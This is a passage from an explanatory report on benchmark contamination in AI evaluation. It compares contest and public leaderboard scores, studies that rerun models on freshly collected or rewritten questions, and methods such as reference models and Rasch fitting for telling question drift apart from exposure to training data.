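| Leading score on ARC-AGI-1, 2024 | 55.5% | 53.6% |
| Leading score on ARC-AGI-2, 2025 | 24.0% | 54% |

The tracks therefore differ in models, computing power and questions, and any of these could contribute to a gap between their scores. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the 2025 contest winner spent $0.20 per puzzle. The 54 percent score came from Gemini 3 Pro running in a harness, at $31 per puzzle. Without that harness, Gemini scored 31 percent at $0.81 per puzzle, so most of the lead over the contest winner came from extra work on each puzzle.

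Gemini may also have benefited from familiarity with ARC. The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but a version of Gemini 3 correctly identified which colour each number in a puzzle stood for. Chollet and colleagues conclude that its training data contained plenty of ARC material, though they can't say how much this raised its score.

ARC Prize accepts an outside team's score on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private puzzles only if it is within 3 points of the system's score on the public puzzles. This catches systems that have overfitted to the public set. However, a system trained on both the public puzzles and leaked semi-private ones could do equally well on each and pass.

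The organisers also had to decide how much of a company's own software to allow. For ARC-AGI-3 they report separate scores for a standard harness and for one that uses the company's memory features, including stored reasoning that outsiders can't read. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who devised the tests, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but found it acceptable if they report the settings and cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists a cost of $26,000 for a score of 62.7 percent, despite the foundation's stated limit of $10,000 per run.

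### Whether to admit closed models

A contest that excludes closed models, like the K Prize, may be a poor measure of what AI can do. In 2025 the best offline entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored less than half as high as the best commercial system. Customers also buy a service that includes filters and routing, so they can learn what they will get from a test of that service.

The 2026 results suggest that the exclusion now limits scores less. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four offline teams passed 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and that the best scored 91.25 percent. Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 percent on the semi-private set in July. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, the offline winner scored 72.56 percent, while GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent with OpenAI's memory features.

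Better compression helped offline entrants. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the live ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard with four L4 processors, the same hardware the K Prize supplied. The original model had 176 billion parameters, far too many for that hardware without compression. At three bits per parameter, the model takes up about 66 gigabytes, which fits even before the further trimming Frieder describes.

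But Frieder's system was built for these puzzles, with a separate procedure for each contest. Its score shows what a skilled team can get from an open model on a known kind of task, not how well open models do in general. For instance, the one open-weight entry in First Proof solved none of its research problems. Excluding closed models is therefore reasonable for comparing methods fairly, but not for finding the strongest system.

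For some sources, organisers could include closed models without freezing them. In a bug-fixing contest, they could send each new report to these models on the day it appears and store the proposed fixes. The request, at time t, only has to come before the first answer, at time a (t < a). The company can update or withdraw its model later without affecting the stored fixes, as with CASP's predictions.

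The organisers would have to pay for answers to many reports that they later discard. If one report in ten proves usable, each scored answer costs as much as ten requests. A model's total could also combine answers from several versions, so it would describe the service over those months rather than one fixed model. The organisers still couldn't tell whether the model they named was the one that answered.

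## What a lower score on later data shows

When frozen models score lower on newly collected questions than similar models did on an old benchmark, the difference shows how much contamination raised the old score only if nothing else changed between the two tests. Usually several other things also changed.

### The gap between 7.5 and 75 percent

Konwinski (2024), in *Konwinski Prize*, wrote that he had always wondered "how the leaderboard would change if the test set weren't public". His contest's winner solved 7.5 percent of the problems in July 2025, when the best reported scores on SWE-bench Verified were about 75 percent. In comparing the two tests, Digital Watch noted that models may have trained on SWE-bench's material, which could lead readers to attribute the whole gap to contamination.

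But the two scores come from different models, tested under different conditions. Anyone who runs SWE-bench Verified can choose the limits. The research group Epoch AI reports in its *SWE-bench Verified* that it lets a model read and write up to 2 million new tokens per task. A K Prize entry had about five minutes per task, and a model would have to process some 6,700 tokens a second to use 2 million in that time.

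| | K Prize | Leading results on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Open-weight, and small enough for 96 gigabytes of memory | Commercial models of any size |
| Compute | Four L4 processors for about four to six minutes per problem | Chosen by the tester, and often far more |
| Internet access | None | Varies, but Epoch AI also allows none |
| Scoring | Possibly with deductions for wrong changes | Percentage of tasks solved |
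| Problems | 120 bugs reported after the deadline | 500 older bugs from 12 Python projects, each reviewed by three engineers |

The scoring rule may have lowered the K Prize result. SWE-bench reports the percentage of tasks solved, so a wrong change counts the same as no change. If the K Prize deducted points for wrong changes, entrants had a reason to skip problems they were unsure about, some of which they would have solved. The choice of projects also matters, because Prathifkumar and colleagues' results suggest that models have learned the file names in SWE-bench's 12 projects well and that this helps them even on bugs that weren't in their training data.

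Model size probably explains a large part of the gap. On SWE-bench Verified, Badertdinov and colleagues tested three open models that would have fit on the K Prize's hardware, two of them only in compressed form. With a simple harness, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 4.9 percent of the tasks, Qwen2.5-72B solved 11.3 percent and Llama-3.3-70B solved 18.1 percent. A better harness or extra training would have raised these scores, and the K Prize's time limit would have lowered them. Still, models of this size scored far below 75 percent on the old, public test too.

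The K Prize team could have answered Konwinski's question more directly by running the same frozen entries on SWE-bench Verified, but nobody seems to have published such a result.

The same mistake is easy to make with newer benchmarks. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a top score of 97 percent on 1 September 2026, and the company no longer runs new models on the benchmark because the scores have saturated. That month, Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reported 38.8 percent for its top model, Claude Fable 5.1, on tasks from companies' private code. Solutions to these tasks aren't on the public internet, so exposure may account for some of the 58-point gap. But Real-SWE has only ten tasks, and they cover work such as billing and customer migration, often across several services.

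### The same models on old and new bugs

Badertdinov and colleagues removed many of these differences by running the same seven open models on both SWE-bench Verified and the SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025, with the same harness and prompts. The models, from 2024 and early 2025, are now old, but the comparison is still useful for its design.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 | Share of the score lost |
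|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.7% | 21.3% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3-1226 | 35.2% | 21.9% | 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 18% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 35% |

With the same models and harness, scores fell by about a third on average. The K Prize gap is much larger, since going from 75 to 7.5 percent would be a 90 percent drop.

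Contamination may not explain even the loss of a third. The SWE-rebench tasks come from 169 projects instead of 12, and the team checked them automatically, whereas engineers checked the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks may be badly described or impossible to solve from the bug report, which would lower every model's score. All seven models came out after SWE-bench was published in 2023, so they could have seen the old tasks. Without a model that couldn't have seen them, there is no way to tell how much harder the new tasks are.

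The two DeepSeek models are versions of the same system, released three months apart. The later version scored 4.5 points higher on SWE-bench Verified but 0.6 points lower on the new tasks. The update may have mostly improved performance on familiar problems, but the later version scored 2.6 points higher on SWE-rebench tasks from January, and differences this small could easily be chance.

### School mathematics rewritten

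Researchers can make the comparison fairer by writing new questions that match the old ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems from 2021. The team had people write new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and had to produce one that took the same number of steps to solve. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the answers, and the team discarded any problem where their answer differed from the writer's. The final set, GSM1k, contains 1,205 of the 2,108 problems.

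The team checked the match in three ways:

- They showed 19 people groups of five problems, four from GSM8k and one from GSM1k. The participants picked out the new problem 21.83 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20 percent.
- They gave 14 people 15 minutes on each set. These people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.
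- They tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8k. Both models did about equally well on the two sets.

The third check includes unexposed models, which the SWE-rebench comparison lacked. It is not very sensitive, though, because both models are weak and probably solved few problems in either set.

The largest drop among the 2024 models was 8 percentage points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, did about as well on both sets. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, so it hadn't just memorised answers.

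Zhang and colleagues found that models that gave GSM8k's text higher probabilities, a common sign of exposure, tended to have larger score drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but gave the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it on artificially generated solution steps, which may have exposed it to the reasoning for GSM8k problems without the problems themselves. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, although their public training data contains a few GSM8k problems.

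A lower score on later questions that are well matched to the old ones is good evidence that the old score was too high, but it doesn't show that the old questions were in the training data. Developers may instead have trained on similar problems, or picked the version of the model that did best on the benchmark.

A score that does not drop on later data is also ambiguous. Training on the test questions raises a model's score only on those it would otherwise get wrong, so a model that could solve 95 percent of them anyway can gain at most 5 points. By June 2024 the best models were scoring over 95 percent on GSM8k, and they may have trained on all of it without much effect on their scores.

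### New pictures for old image benchmarks

Evidence from before chatbots gives more reason for caution. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had used for almost a decade. They took pictures from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions and, for ImageNet, used only photographs uploaded at around the same time as the old ones. Every model still did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

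Recht and colleagues divided such a drop into three parts. Let A(S) be a model's accuracy on the old test and A(S′) its accuracy on the new one. Let A(D) and A(D′) be the accuracies it would have on an unlimited supply of pictures of the old and new kinds. Then:

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The bracket with A(S) and A(D) is the advantage a model gained from its developers' repeated use of the old test. The bracket with A(D) and A(D′) is the difference in difficulty. The rest is due to chance in the choice of new pictures, and chance could explain only about one point of the drop on ImageNet's 10,000 new pictures.

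A single model's scores can't separate overuse of the old test from a difference in difficulty, so the researchers looked at models from different years. If years of tuning had inflated the old scores, the newest models should have lost the most. In fact they lost slightly less. The best-fitting line for ImageNet was:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

AlexNet, a model from 2012, fell by 12.5 points, from 56.5 to 44.0 percent. The model with the best original score fell by 10.7 points, from 82.9 to 72.2. The models' ranking stayed almost the same. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and they could reproduce the old scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate pictures. So a model's score on a benchmark can fall by more than 10 points because of small differences in how people select the questions, even when they try to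 copy the original procedure.

### Overfitting in Kaggle contests

The study of Kaggle leaderboards that Sculley and colleagues cite, also led by Roelofs, found that public scores predicted the private ranking well, even though thousands of teams may enter the same contest. *The Ladder* (2015) examines one contest on predicting the quality of photographs, with 1,785 valid submissions. The 50 leading submissions did slightly worse on the public data than on the private data, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. But the researchers chose those 50 by their private scores, so some of them were probably just lucky on the private data.

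There are also clear cases of overfitting. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on detecting the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, with close to 2,000 participants. Lubos Motl's team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. It led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. *MLE-bench* (2024) tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests and compares them with the private leaderboards because submissions sometimes overfit the public ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows several contests with large average gaps between public and private scores, though some may come from differences between the two sets of data.

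These cases are compatible with the study that Sculley and colleagues cite. Falling from first to eighth among almost 2,000 participants matters a lot to the team, but it hardly changes the overall ranking. A reused test can separate good entries from bad ones without reliably identifying the best one.

Sculley and colleagues write that they were "deeply surprised" by how little overfitting there was, but they don't think the finding applies to language models. The makers of an image classifier learned about the test only through their scores, whereas some language models will have seen more of the test questions in training than others. Sculley and colleagues also say it is arguably meaningless to check whether a language model's training and test examples come from the same distribution, because the range of possible prompts is so large.

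Exposure in training can raise scores far more than repeated scoring can, as the 22-point gain in Dekoninck and colleagues' experiment shows. But the sceptics' finding about rankings has some support among language models too. On SWE-rebench's new tasks, the two DeepSeek versions swapped places, as did Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Maverick, while the other three models kept their ranks. An old benchmark with inflated scores may still separate strong models from weak ones if the models differ enough.

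### Telling drift from exposure

Drift is a change over time in the difficulty or kind of questions that a source produces. For example, a software project may fix its simplest bugs first, or programming contest organisers may set harder problems because AI models can solve the usual ones. Scores then fall even if no model has seen any of the questions.

Researchers can estimate drift by testing a model whose training cutoff is earlier than all the questions. Suppose that they have questions from two periods. The older model's cutoff comes before both periods, while the newer model's cutoff falls between them. In this invented example, the scores are:

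| Model | Earlier questions | Later questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, which can't have seen either set | 40% | 34% | 6 points |
| Newer model, which may have seen the earlier set | 55% | 41% | 14 points |

The older model's 6-point drop can't come from exposure, so it serves as an estimate of drift. If drift also cost the newer model 6 points, the other 8 of its 14 points need another explanation, and exposure to the earlier questions is an obvious candidate. With N₁ and N₂ as the newer model's scores in the two periods, and O₁ and O₂ as the older model's, the estimate is:

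excess drop = (N₁ − N₂) − (O₁ − O₂) = 14 − 6 = 8 points

By this estimate, the newer model would have scored 47 percent on the earlier questions without exposure. It would still have outscored the older model, but by 7 points instead of 15.

The calculation assumes that, without exposure, both models would have lost the same number of points. But drift might remove the same share of each model's score. The older model lost 15 percent of its score, and a 15 percent loss would take the newer model from 55 to 46.75, which reduces the excess to 5.75 points. If stronger models lose fewer points to drift, as they did on ImageNet, the excess is more than 8 points.

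A recent coding benchmark shows how unequal such drops can be. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, made the second version of its test deliberately harder. Its model solutions change 89 percent more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for six models on both versions:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
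|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

SWE-2's score fell 17 points more than Claude Opus 5.5's. Exposure would explain the extra drop if the added difficulty affected both models equally, but it is at least as plausible that longer tasks are harder for some models than for others. Comparing two models' drops is much more reliable when the questions have changed only a little.

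The newer model may also have a legitimate advantage on the earlier questions. If many of them concern a software library released after the older model's cutoff, the newer model may have learned the library from its documentation without seeing any test questions. Part of the 8 points would then come from that knowledge. The opposite error occurs if the older model's stated cutoff is wrong and it has seen some of the earlier questions. Its own drop then includes some effect of exposure, so the estimate of drift is too high and the excess is too low.

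The 8-point excess could also be due to chance, because the estimate combines the errors of four scores. With 200 questions in each period and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the 95 percent margin of error is almost 10 points, which is larger than the excess.

Four of the models that Badertdinov and colleagues tested came out before January 2025, so they couldn't have trained on the SWE-rebench tasks from January or from March and April. All four scored slightly higher on the later tasks, by 0.5 to 3.0 points (1.9 on average), so the later tasks were probably a little easier for these models. GPT-4.1, released in April, scored 4.4 points lower on the later tasks. Its excess drop, compared with the older models' average, is therefore about 6.3 points, but with so few tasks this is still weak evidence of contamination.

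Using several older models also shows how much drift varies between models. With enough of them, researchers could plot the later scores against the earlier ones, fit a line, as Recht and colleagues did, and measure how far the newer model falls below it. This method doesn't assume that every model loses the same number of points.

### Comparing one round with the next

Organisers of a repeated contest face the same problem when they want to know whether entries have improved. To address it, they can run a few unchanged reference models in every round. Suppose that the reference models' average score falls from 30 percent in the first round to 24 percent in the second, while the winning score falls from 45 to 43 percent. The winner's lead over the reference models has grown from 15 points to 19, which suggests that the entries improved and the test became harder.

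Badertdinov and colleagues plan to keep running existing models on new tasks. Stored copies of open-weight models are the best references. Organisers also have to keep the harness the same, or rerun the reference models when it changes. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly on the same tasks. Epoch AI reran the most important models and removed the older results from its default chart.

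The references should cover a wide range of ability, since a model that solves almost none of the tasks will score about the same if they become harder. As entries improve, the organisers will need stronger references, and they should run each new one alongside the old ones for at least one round. Errors accumulate with each link between rounds. If each link has an independent standard error of 2 points, a comparison across four links has a standard error of 4 points.

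A statistical model can put the rounds on a common scale. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* reports a fit of the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, to the results of 134 AI systems on 500 tasks. It gives each system an ability θ and each task a difficulty z. The probability that the system solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − z)))

A system whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of success, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73 percent chance. The lab fitted the model to 80 percent of the 67,000 results and tested it on the rest. When one success and one failure from the remaining results were compared, the model had given the success a higher probability about 94 percent of the time.

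To link two rounds, organisers would keep each reference model's ability fixed and use its new results to estimate the difficulty of the new tasks. They could then calculate the new entrants' abilities on the old scale. But the Rasch model assumes that a single ability determines success on every task, so it can fail when new tasks require a different skill, even if it fits one benchmark well.

Organisers can avoid drift by dividing each round's questions at random and publishing only one half. Recht and colleagues would have preferred a test of this kind, with one half hidden for several years, but they knew of none for ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Sculley and colleagues point to a newer example, the FACTS Grounding leaderboard, which publishes half of its test set. If a later model does much better on the published half, drift can't be the reason, because both halves come from the same source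 and period.

The hidden half stays secret only if the organisers run the models themselves. Training on one half can also raise the score on the other, as it did by 10 points in Dekoninck and colleagues' experiment. The gap between the halves is then smaller than the total inflation caused by the exposure.
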